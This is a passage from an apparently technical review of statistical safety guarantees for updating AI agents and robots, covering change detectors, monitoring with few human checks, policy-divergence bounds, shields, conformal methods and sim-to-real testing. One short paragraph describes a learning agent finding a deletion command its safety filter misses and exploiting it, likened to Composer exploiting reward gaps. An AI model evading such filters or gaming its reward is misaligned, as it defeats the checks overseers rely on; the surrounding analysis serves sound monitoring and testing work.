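These figures also assume that the change happens when monitoring starts. While the agent behaves well, the bettor slowly loses money. After 10,000 trials at the original rate, the bettor typically has about $0.05 left, and detecting a doubling of that rate would then take about 15,700 trials. Change detectors avoid this by adding up the winnings of many imaginary bettors, with a new one starting at each trial, so some always start just before the change. *E-detectors* (2022) generalises this approach and gives explicit upper bounds on the average delay, including for yes-or-no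 outcomes such as violations.

In return, the developer accepts a weaker guarantee. A change detector that runs forever will eventually raise a false alarm, so the guarantee sets a minimum for the average time before that happens. If the minimum is 20,000 trials, the refund agent will run for at least 67 days on average before a false alarm. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) notes that methods that instead limit the probability of a false alarm often take longer to detect a real change.

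### Monitoring with few checked outcomes

All these tests require knowing whether each trial contained a violation, and having people check every trial is expensive. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines a few human checks with many automatic ones. Suppose an AI judge flags 3% of 15,000 requests that nobody has reviewed. On another 1,000 requests, people find violations in 1% and the judge flags 2.5%. The judge's figure is therefore about 1.5 percentage points too high, and the corrected estimate is 3% − 1.5% = 1.5%. This correction works even with a poor judge, but a better judge makes the estimate more precise.

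The monitor raises an alarm when the data show, at a chosen confidence level, that the average error rate since deployment exceeds the original rate by more than a tolerance. In one experiment, a language model began receiving harder questions at step 200, with one human-checked answer and 15 unchecked answers per step. Its average error rate passed the limit at step 280. The alarm came at about step 500, only slightly earlier than step 530, when it came using the human-checked answers alone. By default, the experiments allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, which is high for a safety monitor.

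An average since deployment is also slow to show a change after a long good period. If an agent's violation rate doubles after 10,000 trials, the average has risen by only 50% after another 10,000. Methods that use no human checks need assumptions about the model's errors that Zhang and colleagues consider hard to verify. In their image-recognition experiment, one such method never raised an alarm.

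*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that raises alarms faster by betting on how unusual each new prediction error is. The monitor ranks the error among those from earlier cases. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely, so profit from betting on large errors is evidence of a change. When the mix of cases shifts mildly, the monitor gives more weight to earlier cases that resemble the new ones, which avoids unnecessary alarms. On three datasets, it detected harmful changes after about 115 to 190 cases on average, while a comparable method that tracked the error rate directly took about 475 to 810. But the monitor needs the correct answer for every case, and the experiments tested fixed prediction models rather than learning agents.

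A second monitor in *WATCH* tracks only the inputs. If the main alarm goes off while the inputs look normal, Prinster and colleagues conclude that the relationship between inputs and correct answers has changed. For a learning agent, the policy could have changed instead, so the developer would also need to run a frozen copy of the policy on the same cases.

Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026), in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, found that when an agent is supposed to learn, a monitor with a fixed baseline raises alarms about legitimate learning, while one whose baseline moves with the agent misses harmful changes that happen slowly enough. They conjecture that no monitor can avoid this trade-off. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) checked 189 hosted models every hour for more than four months and found signs of many undisclosed changes, but its method compares neighbouring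 periods and so could miss gradual ones. A developer can avoid part of the problem by monitoring the violation rate against a fixed limit, since an agent can learn new skills without breaking more rules.

After an alarm, the developer may have to discard earlier statistical guarantees as well as the latest version. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, points out that guarantees from before a change may need to be suspended and rebuilt under the new conditions. If the refund agent's alarm takes 26 days to detect a change, any bound the developer calculated from pooled trials during that time may mix data from before and after the change.

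## Can safety be guaranteed through updates without testing each one?

Safety can carry over from one version to the next without new tests if something limits what an update can change. The limit can apply to the agent's behaviour, to its weights or to the commands that reach the outside world.

### How much harm can a small drift do?

Many training methods keep a new policy close to a trusted one. *Conformal Policy Control* traces the reasoning behind them to work from 2002, which showed that the new policy's risk is at most the old policy's risk plus a penalty that grows with the distance between the two policies. This bound is more useful when the penalty is small.

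Take an episode of T steps, and suppose that the KL divergence between the old and new versions' action probabilities averages at most κ per step over the old version's episodes. The environment responds to the same action in the same way for both versions, so it adds nothing, and the divergence over a whole episode is at most Tκ. Let a be the probability that an episode contains a violation under the old version, and b the probability under the new one. Sorting episodes into those with and without a violation discards information, which cannot increase the divergence, so

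a × ln(a/b) + (1 − a) × ln((1 − a)/(1 − b)) ≤ Tκ

The left side is zero when b equals a, and as b rises, its slope is (b − a)/(b(1 − b)). Since b(1 − b) is never more than 1/4, the slope is at least 4(b − a), and the left side is at least 2(b − a)². This gives a limit known as Pinsker's inequality:

b − a ≤ √(Tκ/2)

With a divergence of 0.01 per step over 100 steps, the violation probability could rise by √(1/2), or about 0.71, so the limit is almost worthless. Yet a divergence of 0.01 is small, roughly equivalent to an agent choosing an action 57% of the time instead of 50%. To limit the rise to 0.001, the divergence could be at most 2 × 10⁻⁸ per step, which would let the agent increase how often it chooses that action from 50% to only 50.01%.

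The first inequality allows a larger divergence if the developer already knows that the old rate is low. If the old rate is 1 in 1,000 and the developer will accept 2 in 1,000, the divergence can be about 3 in a million per step. That is 150 times the previous limit, but it only allows a probability to move from 50% to 50.12%.

Limiting the ratio of action probabilities works better for rare violations. As with recorded episodes, if an update makes no action more than r times as likely at any step, the new violation rate is at most r^T times the old rate.

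| Steps per episode | Largest rise in violation probability at a divergence of 0.01 per step | Largest multiple of the old rate at a ratio of 1.01 per step | Largest multiple at a ratio of 1.1 per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.07 | 1.01 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 0.22 | 1.1 | 2.6 |
| 100 | 0.71 | 2.7 | 14,000 |
| 1,000 | no limit | 21,000 | over 10⁴¹ |

A ratio limit of 1.01 also keeps the divergence from the new version to the old below 0.01 per step, but it gives a stronger guarantee. Over 100 steps, it lets a violation rate of 0.1% rise to at most 0.27%, while the divergence limit alone would allow a rise of 71 percentage points. Neither limit is practical for long episodes. Each token a language model writes is a step, so to guarantee that the violation rate at most doubles over 1,000 tokens, no token could become more than 0.07% more likely.

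### Staying close to a tested policy

*SPoRt* (Cloete, Vertovec and Abate, 2025) uses a ratio limit to train a new policy from an already tested base policy. At each step, the program replaces the new policy's action probabilities with the closest ones that respect the limit.

In their experiment, a simulated robot had to reach a goal in time without entering a hazard. About 10,000 runs of the base policy gave an upper bound of 0.9% on its failure rate, with a 1 in 10 million chance that this bound is wrong. Because episodes lasted at most 21 steps, the bound for a new policy at a ratio of 1.12 is 0.009 × 1.12^21, or 9.7%. At a ratio of about 1.25, it reaches 100%. The robot improved only slightly at 1.12, reaching the goal in 13.7 steps on average, down from 14.0.

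Cloete and colleagues had to shorten the episodes to get even this result. They made the robot choose actions a tenth as often and cut the maximum episode length from 100 steps to 21. With 100 steps, the bound would have reached 100% at a ratio of 1.05.

The real risk was much lower than the guaranteed bound. For ratios up to 1.25, tests of 1,000 episodes gave upper bounds of about 2.5%. A policy trained under the limit stayed at about 2.5% even at a ratio of 100, although a policy trained without regard to the hazard became much more dangerous. But these lower figures come from testing the new policies, and the guarantee was meant to make that testing unnecessary.

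Because the method compares every version with the base policy, a single test of the base policy covers any number of updates, which is a large advantage for a learning agent. If all 1,752 versions in a year stay within a ratio of 1.12, the 9.7% bound holds for all of them at once, with no need to divide an error budget among them. The bound also requires the environment and the starting situations to stay the same.

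*Conformal Policy Control* also caps the ratio of the new policy's action probabilities to those of a safe policy, but it estimates the new policy's risk instead of assuming the worst. Suppose the safe version of the refund agent approves 1% of suspicious refunds, while a newly trained version would approve 20% and ask a person about the other 80%. With a cap of 2, the method cuts the 20% to 2 × 1% = 2% and leaves the 80% unchanged. It then rescales the two numbers to add up to 100%, which gives an approval rate of 2.4%.

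The method chooses the cap by starting with a very strict one and loosening it step by step. For each cap, it estimates the risk by reweighting the safe version's records, then adds an allowance for one unseen case with the worst possible outcome. It stops before the total exceeds the user's tolerance. If all n records have equal weight and contain no violation, the allowance is 1/(n + 1), so a tolerance of 1 in 1,000 requires at least 999 records. This is a third of the 3,000 trials that the rule of three requires, because the guarantee is weaker. It holds on average over all the sets of records the developer might have collected, rather than with 95% confidence.

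The guaranteed risk also rises with how much the cap depends on individual records. If replacing one record would change the cap by 1% on average, the guaranteed risk rises from 0.1% to about 1.1%. This increase matters little when the tolerance is 20%, as in one of the paper's experiments, but it makes the method hard to use for rare violations.

### Certifying a region of weights

Although the distance between weights is a poor guide to behaviour, it is sometimes possible to prove that every network within a certain range of weights obeys a rule. Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026), in *SAFEADAPT*, use such a proof to let an agent learn a new task without becoming unsafe on the old one. Their method, SafeAdapt, has three phases:

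1. List every state in which at least one action could lead straight to danger, and label the actions that are safe there.
2. Find the largest box around the current weights in which the network provably prefers a safe action in every listed state.
3. Train on the new task with any standard method, and after each update move any weight that has left the box back to its edge.

The proof in the second phase requires the safe actions to have enough total probability. If two of an agent's actions are safe, their total must exceed 2/3. The more likely of the two then has a probability above 1/3, while the unsafe actions together have less than 1/3, so the agent's most probable action is safe. The program checks a whole box of weights by computing the lowest value this total could take anywhere in the box.

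Suppose a tiny network chooses the safe action whenever its two weights add up to more than 2.4, and the weights are now 1.0 and 2.0. A box that lets each weight move by up to 0.25 in either direction is safe, because the lowest possible sum is 0.75 + 1.75 = 2.5. If training moves the weights to 1.3 and 1.6, the program changes them to the nearest values inside the box, 1.25 and 1.75. The unchanged update would also have been safe, since 1.3 + 1.6 = 2.9, so the box is stricter than necessary.

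Anisimov and colleagues tested the method on two simple games. In Frozen Lake, the agent crosses a grid to reach a goal without falling into holes, and the holes are in different places in the new task. In Poisoned Apple, it collects safe apples and avoids poisoned ones, and the apples are in different places in the new task. They compared SafeAdapt with unrestricted training and with elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which penalises changes to weights that were important for the old task. The table gives averages over ten training runs.

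| Game | Training on the new task | Dangerous states of the old task with a safe choice | Safe episodes on the old task | Score on the old task | Score on the new task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake | Unrestricted | 88% | 10% | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Frozen Lake | EWC | 94% | 60% | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Frozen Lake | SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Poisoned Apple | Unrestricted | 93% | 100% | 0.91 | 0.96 |
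| Poisoned Apple | EWC | 93% | 100% | 1.02 | 0.86 |
| Poisoned Apple | SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 0.91 | 0.96 |

In Frozen Lake, after unrestricted training, the agent made the wrong choice in only 12% of the dangerous states, but 90% of the episodes became unsafe. In Poisoned Apple, it made the wrong choice in 7% of the dangerous states, but no episodes were unsafe because it never reached those states. Running episodes would not have revealed these wrong choices, but a later update could have led the agent to those states.

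The guarantee covers only the old task, so the agent can still fall into one of the new holes while it learns. It also requires a finite set of states, a complete and correct list of unsafe actions, and an agent that always takes the action it rates highest. A language model that samples its words at random does not meet the last condition. The box may also contain no policy that is good at the new task. On grids of up to 8 × 8 squares, SafeAdapt stayed perfectly safe on the old task and lost only a little performance on the new one. However, Anisimov and colleagues have shown it only in grid worlds, and they expect the boxes to become more restrictive for larger networks.

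### Shields that hold whatever the policy learns

A shield, or safety filter, checks each action before the agent carries it out and replaces it if it is too risky. The filter that blocks deletions outside a project folder is a simple example. In physical tasks, an action that is harmless now can make a later accident unavoidable, as when a car goes too fast to stop in time. The shield therefore needs a model of what happens next.

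*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) uses a task policy to pursue reward and a backup policy solely to stay safe. Before each action, the shield calculates the chance that the agent would ever break the rule if it took that action and then followed the backup policy. If that chance is below the step's budget, the agent takes the action. Otherwise, the backup policy chooses the action.

The chance of a violation in the whole episode is at most ε if the step budgets add up to at most ε and the backup policy would keep the risk below ε from the start. For a limit of 1% over 100 steps, each step can have a budget of 1 in 10,000. The proof holds for any task policy, so it covers every update to that policy without a new test.

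It does require the shield to calculate the risks correctly. If the shield has to learn how the environment behaves, Goodall and Belardinelli's theorem requires a number of visits to each combination of state and action that grows with

(H/ε′)² × number of states

where H is the number of steps within which a danger becomes apparent and ε′ is slightly below the step budget. With H = 10 and a budget of 1 in 10,000, the first factor alone is 10 billion. Testing one version directly for a violation rate of 1 in 10,000 takes only 30,000 trials. The theorem describes the worst case, and in small simulated environments, learned shields met their safety targets almost every time. Still, the calculation shows how much a shield's guarantee depends on prior knowledge of the environment. Changes in the environment can also make that knowledge wrong, as when a car's brakes weaken.

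### What do conformal methods guarantee?

Several recent methods use conformal prediction to allow for errors in a learned model. Suppose a developer has 99 past errors in a model's predictions and wants a margin that the next error will exceed at most 10% of the time. The 90th smallest error works as that margin if the old and new cases are exchangeable, meaning every order of the cases is equally likely. Updates can break this condition, because a new policy leads to different cases.

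Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, give the example of a car that keeps out of a zone around a pedestrian's predicted path. If an update makes the car drive differently, the pedestrian may react differently and leave the zone. Their method therefore collects new episodes with the current policy, calculates the radius q that the zone should have had, and adds an allowance for the effect of the next update. If q is smaller than the current radius r, the next radius is

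(q + gr)/(1 + g)

where g limits how strongly a change in the radius can affect other people's movements, by way of the car's plan. In a test with simulated quadcopters, r was 8 metres, q was 1.31 metres and g was 0.6, so the next radius was (1.31 + 4.8)/1.6 = 3.82 metres. By the fifth update it had shrunk to about 1 metre. In a separate test with a pedestrian, a version of the method without the allowance failed badly. During the early updates, the pedestrian left the zone in nearly every episode.

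This guarantee is a probability per episode. For each round of data, there is 95% confidence that the next policy will be safe in at least 90% of its episodes. The developer can use the next policy without testing it first, but must collect fresh data from the current one. The pedestrian test used 1,000 episodes per update. The method subtracts √(ln(1/δ)/2n) from the permitted failure rate, where δ is the 5% chance of error and n is the number of episodes. For a limit of 1 failure in 1,000 episodes, the subtraction leaves no room for failures unless n is more than 1.5 million.

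*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) guarantees only a long-run average error rate. Its filter estimates how safe each action is. An error is an estimate that proves too optimistic by more than the filter's current margin, and the filter becomes more cautious after each one. With a target error rate of 5% and an adjustment speed of 0.01, the average error rate after T steps differs from the target by at most 96/T. It could be as high as 14.6% after 1,000 steps and 5.1% after 100,000.

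Such an average permits long runs of errors. After 1,900 steps without an error, the filter has relaxed enough that it could make about 100 in a row, and the average would still be only about 5%. The errors also concern the filter's learned estimate of safety, which may differ from real safety, and the backup policy is learned and uncertified. Huriot and colleagues therefore call the guarantee soft rather than hard.

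A third kind of guarantee weakens as time passes. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, forecasts changes in traffic and blocks manoeuvres that would leave too little room. The chance of losing the safety margin at some point in T steps is at most

⌈T/n⌉ × (α + nq)

where n is the number of steps in each forecast, α is the chance that the traffic conditions fall outside the forecast range, and q is the chance per step that a vehicle has less room than predicted. The brackets mean rounding up. With n = 10, α = 1% and q = 0.1%, the bound is 2% for ten steps and 20% for 100, and it reaches 100% after 500.

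The experimental results were much better than this bound. In a simulated motorway merge where traffic conditions often changed, the collision rate was 17.5% without the filter, 2.0% with a version that lacked the conformal calibration, and 0.2% with the full filter. But the bound assumes that both kinds of forecast are as reliable as stated and that the filter always finds an acceptable manoeuvre. It does not cover cases where the filter finds none and the car falls back on an action such as braking.

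Other conformal shields offer guarantees that depend on similar conditions. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) limits the chance that a shield accepts a sequence of actions that causes a spill, as long as new trajectories are exchangeable with the calibration data. An update that changes which sequences the agent proposes can break that condition. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) recalibrates as conditions change and limits the prediction error at each step, but only while the calibration keeps up with those changes.

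### What does a perfect safety score mean?

Constrained reinforcement learning limits average cost, an approach Goodall and Belardinelli consider often inappropriate where safety is critical. Papers sometimes report perfect scores for methods with stronger guarantees, but readers cannot tell from the score alone what those methods guarantee.

In a task called Bridge Crossing, Goodall and Belardinelli's shield was guaranteed to keep at least 95% of episodes safe, and its measured safety probability was 1.000. The guarantee required complete knowledge of how the environment responds to each action. Their main experiments average the last 100 episodes of ten training runs. If this result was calculated the same way, it is based on 1,000 episodes without a violation, which support an upper bound of 0.3% on the average violation rate. In another task, the same shield scored 0.951 against a target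 of 0.96, a shortfall within the margin of error.

The quadcopters in Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues' test also had no collisions in 100 extra runs after each update. By the rule of three, each set of runs supports an upper bound of 3% on the collision rate, while the method guaranteed only that 90% of episodes would be safe. Three simpler methods without a valid guarantee had no collisions either. The researchers explain that the other aircraft had learned to avoid collisions themselves, so the lack of collisions is weak evidence for any of the methods.

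SafeAdapt's 100% claim applies to every step because a proof covers each dangerous state on the old task. SafeAdapt also needs the most detailed safety knowledge, a correct label for every action in those states. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) allows some risk, with limits between 0.1% and 5%. It calculates the risks from a model of each environment, the largest of which has 100,000 states.

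### Testing the assumptions instead of the versions

Each of these guarantees depends on something other than the current policy, such as a filter, a set of labels or a model of the environment. A developer can test the filter, labels or model by sampling, and one test can cover many versions of the policy if updates don't change what was tested.

Suppose a developer sends 30,000 forbidden deletions, written in many different ways, through a coding agent's filter, and the filter blocks them all. The upper bound on the share it misses is 1 in 10,000. If the agent attempts one forbidden deletion in every 100 tasks, its violation rate is at most 1 in a million. If an update makes it attempt one in every task, the rate is still at most 1 in 10,000. Showing that 1 in 10,000 bound by testing each of the year's 1,752 versions would take about 52 million tasks.

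But the bound applies only to deletions like those in the test, and a learning agent may find a deletion command that the filter doesn't block. If training rewards the agent for completing the task, it may then use that command every time, much as Composer learned to exploit gaps in its reward. The developer should therefore also search for ways around the filter and include the agent's own blocked commands in later tests.

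The same problem affects SafeAdapt's labels. If 3,000 randomly chosen actions labelled as safe are all found to be safe, we can be 95% confident that at most 0.1% of such labels are wrong. But the proof requires every label to be right, and a single wrong one could cause an accident in every episode if the mislabelled action is on the agent's usual route.

For SPoRt, the program can calculate the ratios exactly, so the main uncertainty is whether the environment has changed. The developer can check this by running the base policy again. If its violation rate is still no more than 0.9%, the chance of 15 or more violations in 1,000 new runs is less than 5%. For a conformal method with a 10% limit, the developer can count how often outcomes fall outside the predicted range. In 1,000 independent episodes, 117 or more such outcomes would be enough to reject the limit at the 5% level.

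A shield's model is harder to test once in a way that covers all later updates, because updates change where the agent goes. For example, a delivery robot's records from the street contain no evidence about the loading bay that its next version will enter, where the floor may be wet and the robot may take twice as long to stop.

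## What can simulation trials show about a physical system?

Trials in a simulator are evidence about a physical robot only to the extent that the simulator models the robot's environment correctly. A developer could run each new version of a delivery robot through a million simulated trips overnight. A million trips without a violation would support an upper bound of 3 in a million on the violation rate in the simulator, but not necessarily on the physical robot's rate.

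The sim-to-real gap is the difference between what a policy does in simulation and what it does on the physical system. *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026), a study of dexterous robot grasping, lists contact, motors and sensing among the main sources of this gap. Most simulators treat objects as rigid, simplify their shapes and leave out properties such as stiffness and changes in friction, because calculating them would take too long. An error in friction can greatly change a robot's predicted stopping distance. A robot braking from speed v stops in a distance of v²/(2μg), where μ is the coefficient of friction and g is 9.8 m/s². At 2 metres per second, that is 34 cm on a dry floor with μ = 0.6, and 68 cm on a wet one with μ = 0.3.

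Real motors respond differently from simulated ones. At 2 m/s, a delay of a tenth of a second before braking adds 20 cm to the stopping distance. Simulators also often give the policy the exact position of every object, but a real robot has to estimate positions from its cameras, despite changing light, calibration errors and blocked views.

Other people add to the gap because they react to the robot. In *Sim2Val*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared a simpler driving simulation, where other road users follow fixed paths, with one where they respond to the car. For a measure of near-collisions at intersections, the correlation between the two was only about 0.43. Both were simulations, and real people may react in ways that neither includes.

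### Running the same trial twice

Testers measure the gap with paired trials, running the same policy from the same starting situation once in simulation and once in reality. In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) did this with a robot arm that picks up toy kitchen items. They recreated the arm, cameras and table in a physics simulator and generated 3D models of about 120 objects, each from a single photograph.

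Even with a perfect simulator, the real and simulated outcomes in some pairs will differ by chance, just as two runs of one version can. If a robot fails at random in 10% of trials from every start, the real trial will fail and the simulated one succeed in 10% × 90% = 9% of pairs. Badithela and colleagues reduced this noise by using the same random seed in the real and simulated trials. They also averaged 20 simulated runs for each real start, with the object placed at slightly different points within a 2 cm square.

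### Why clean simulations barely help

Let R be the event that a real trip contains a violation, and S the event that its simulated twin does. Every real violation either has a simulated counterpart or does not, so

P(R) = P(R and S) + P(R and not S) ≤ P(S) + P(R and not S)

The real violation rate is therefore at most the simulated rate, P(S), plus the probability that a violation occurs in reality but not in simulation. A developer can make the bound on P(S) very small by running more simulations, but can measure the second term only with paired trials, each of which includes a real trip.

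Suppose a developer runs 300 paired trips and finds none in which only the real robot broke the rule. By the rule of three, the upper bound on P(R and not S) is 1%. If none of the real trips contained a violation, they would support a bound of 1% without any simulation. Adding a million simulated trips with no violations makes the bound slightly worse, because the 5% chance of error is then split between two terms. With 0.5% for the simulations and 4.5% for the pairs, the total is about 1.03%.

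Simulation helps if it reproduces failures that occur in real trips. If 6 of the 300 real trips contained a violation, the bound from those trips alone would be 3.9%. If the simulator also showed a violation on each of those six trips, and its violation rate over a million trips was 2%, the bound would fall to about 3%.

A betting argument leads to the same limit. *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (Chen and Weng, 2026) uses a bank of simulators to decide how to bet on each real trial. Only real outcomes change the bettor's money, so the resulting interval is valid however bad the simulators are. In tests on artificial data and physical robots, the intervals were on average 51.6% narrower than those of comparable methods. But when no real trial fails, even a perfect simulator cannot improve on the rule of three. In a bet against the hypothesis that the violation rate is p,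 the largest stake allowed multiplies the money by 1/(1 − p) after each trial without a violation. Rejecting p at 95% confidence requires turning $1 into $20, and 300 such trials do that only if p is at least about 1%, so lower rates remain possible.

To get below 1% with the same 300 pairs, the developer has to assume something the pairs cannot establish, such as a limit on how far the real distribution of trips is from the simulated one. Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2023), in *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts*, calculate bounds that tolerate a specified amount of shift, and *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes a similar approach for predicting violations during operation. If the total variation distance is at most 0.1%, the real violation rate is at most the simulated rate plus 0.1%. But the developer has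 to justify the 0.1% some other way, because 300 clean pairs are compatible with a difference ten times as large in the violation rate alone.

An assessor can also use a prior belief about the simulator. Suppose the assessor is 90% confident that at most 1 trip in 100,000 fails in reality but not in simulation. By the conservative Bayesian formula that Zhao and colleagues used for self-driving cars, 755 clean pairs would then be enough for 95% confidence that the rate is at most 1 in 1,000. Without the prior, the assessor would need about 3,000 clean pairs.

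### When failures are common enough to correlate

Simulation is more useful for estimating a failure rate when the robot fails fairly often. Suppose a robot fails on 12 of 100 real trips and, in simulation, on 10 of the same 100. It then fails on 14% of another 10,000 simulated trips. The original 100 trips were apparently easier than average, so a better estimate of the real rate is 12% − 10% + 14% = 16%. This correction is called prediction-powered inference, and Zhang and colleagues' monitor applies it to an AI judge instead of a simulator.

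The method of control variates multiplies the simulated results by a factor β before making the correction. If F is a real result and G its simulated twin, the estimate is

average of (F − βG) over n pairs + β × average of G over k further simulations

With the best choice of β, its variance is

(1/n) × (1 − ρ² × k/(k + n)) × Var(F)

where ρ is the correlation between real and simulated results. Without simulation, the variance would be Var(F)/n. As k grows, each real trial therefore becomes worth up to 1/(1 − ρ²) ordinary ones.

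| Correlation between paired results | Worth of a real trial with 5 extra simulations each | Worth with unlimited simulations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 0.7 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| 0.8 | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| 0.9 | 3.1 | 5.3 |
| 0.995 | 5.7 | 100 |

Luo and colleagues came close to the bottom row with a simulator that reconstructs recorded drives. They estimated how near a car comes to other vehicles at intersections. The correlation between simulated and real results was 0.995, and 138 paired drives with 781 further simulations estimated the average as precisely as 807 real drives. For a walking robot's speed errors, the correlation was only 0.07, and 400 extra simulations reduced the estimate's variance by 0.3%. A network trained to predict the real error from the simulated error and the commanded speed raised the correlation to 0.62, but training it used 50 of the 200 pairs,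 so the variance fell by only about 6%.

Badithela and colleagues tested two policies on their robot arm. One had learned only to put a tomato on a plate, and they tested it on other objects. The other was π₀, a general-purpose robot model they had trained further on seven objects. Each trial was scored between 0 and 1, with partial credit for a grasp. Each estimate used 60 paired trials and between 700 and 2,100 additional simulations.

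| Policy | Average real score | Correlation | Variance of real scores | Variance of real minus simulated scores | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato policy | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.104 | 0.054 | over 25% |
| π₀, four starting positions | 0.83 | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 | over 20% |
| π₀, without the hardest position | 0.98 | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 | none |

For the tomato policy, the width of the 90% confidence interval shrank from 0.187 to 0.16. More simulations would not have narrowed it much further, because most of the remaining uncertainty came from the 60 real trials. The method also assumes that the extra simulated objects come from the same distribution as the real ones, but most of the extra objects came from a separate online collection. π₀ scored 0.82 on copies of the real objects and 0.77 on the other simulated objects. That difference may be chance, but if the collections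 really differ, the estimate is about 0.05 too low.

The last row, where π₀ almost always succeeded, matters most for safety because a robot that is safe enough to deploy will usually be in the same position. π₀'s few real failures there were unrelated to the simulated ones, and simulation added only noise. To reach a correlation of 0.8 when both failure rates are 10%, the simulated robot has to fail in 82% of the trials in which the real one fails. If there are no failures in 300 pairs, nobody can estimate the correlation.

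Assuming a correlation between simulated and real failures already assumes most of the conclusion. For rare failures, a correlation of 0.8 is possible only if the real failure rate is at most about 1.6 (1/0.8²) times the simulated rate. Luo and colleagues themselves warn that estimates of average performance may not capture safety-critical concerns.

### Measuring how close the robot came

A continuous safety margin makes use of near misses, which a count of failures ignores. Suppose a rule requires a delivery robot to stay at least 50 cm from people. Let the margin of a trip be the robot's smallest distance from anyone, minus 50 cm, so that a negative margin is a violation. The shortfall of a paired trip is the simulated margin minus the real one. If the real margin is negative, then either the shortfall was greater than some allowance g or the simulated margin was less than g. Therefore

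real violation rate ≤ P(simulated margin < g) + P(shortfall > g)

The developer can set g to the largest shortfall in n paired trips. By the conformal argument, the next trip's shortfall exceeds g with probability at most 1/(n + 1) on average. Limiting that probability to 1% therefore requires 99 pairs, and limiting it to 0.1% requires 999. To meet these limits with 95% confidence rather than on average, the developer needs 299 and 2,995 pairs, the same as the number of clean real trials needed.

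The largest shortfall may come from one odd trip. With 473 pairs, the developer can use the second largest instead and still be 95% confident that at most 1% of trips would have a larger shortfall. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) applies the same mathematics to real trips alone, which gives the exact binomial bound.

A continuous margin does not remove the limit either, but it can lower the bound a lot if the developer assumes something about large shortfalls. Suppose the shortfalls in 300 pairs average zero, with a standard deviation of 4 cm and a maximum of 12 cm. In a million simulated trips, the margin was below 30 cm only ten times. If shortfalls follow a normal distribution, one of more than 30 cm is 7.5 standard deviations above the mean and practically impossible. The upper bound on the real violation rate is then about 17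 in a million, nearly 600 times lower than the 1% bound from counting failures.

All of that improvement depends on assuming a normal distribution. If 1 trip in 500 crosses a wet patch that adds 34 cm to the braking distance, there is a 55% chance that 300 pairs include no such trip. The recorded shortfalls would then look just as harmless, even though 0.2% of trips would have shortfalls of more than 30 cm.

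A measured gap can also serve for testing many policies. Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022), in *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, used this on small wheeled robots and a four-legged one:

1. Put the real robot in a random position, give it a random command and record where it is one time-step later.
2. Compare this with the prediction of a simple model, and repeat.
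3. Take the largest error, and add random disturbances of up to that size to the simulator.
4. Test controllers in the disturbed simulator until one is safe enough.

With 600 observations of the wheeled robots, Akella and colleagues could be 95% confident that at least 99.5% of errors would be no larger than the largest one observed. With 100 observations of the four-legged robot, they could be equally confident about at least 97% of errors. They could then test at least ten sets of controllers for each robot, in 500 random scenarios per set, without using the hardware. The chosen controllers succeeded in all 40 real runs with the wheeled robots and all 10 with the four-legged one. Those runs alone support upper bounds on the failure rate of 7% for the wheeled robots and 26% for the four-legged one.

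The guarantee on the gap covers a single time-step, while a run could last 200 steps. If each step independently has a 0.5% chance of an error larger than the allowance, 63% of 200-step runs contain at least one such error. The simulated disturbances are also random at each step, so they tend to cancel out, whereas a real robot with a worn wheel always pulls to the same side. The successful runs are encouraging, but the calculation does not show that the 99.5% guarantee holds over a whole run.

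### World models as simulators

Building a physics simulator takes a lot of work, and many developers now use world models instead. A world model is a neural network that learns from video to predict what a robot's cameras would show after each action. Validation studies mostly check whether policies that do better in the world model also do better in reality.

Policies' results in a world model often track their results on real robots. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team tested eight versions of a policy for a two-armed robot on 80 combinations of scene and instruction, both on real hardware and in a world model. The world model ranked the versions accurately, but its success rates were lower than the real ones. *RoboWorld* (2026) closely reproduced the ranking of eight policies on RoboArena, a benchmark that uses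 real robots, with 100 hours of computing on one type of graphics processor. In *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026), the correlation between real and predicted success rates was 0.983 across six policies, each with 90 matched sessions. However, the world model received each policy's sequence of actions in advance, so the policies did not have to react to the images it generated.

A world model's failure rates can correlate highly with the real rates across policies and still be wrong. Suppose four policies fail in 5%, 10%, 20% and 40% of real trials, and a world model predicts 1%, 6%, 16% and 36%. The correlation is 1, but the best policy fails five times as often as predicted. Control variates need a different correlation, between the real and simulated results of individual trials with one policy. π₀'s results show that this correlation can be missing.

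The errors go in both directions. Simulated success rates were slightly too high in *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026), which used 20 matched starts per task. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) also found that its world models made tasks easier, although it had only five real runs for each task and policy. According to *DreamTrue* (2026), one cause is that world models sometimes show a robot completing a task after its grasp has failed. The paper's training method reduced the average error in success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points.

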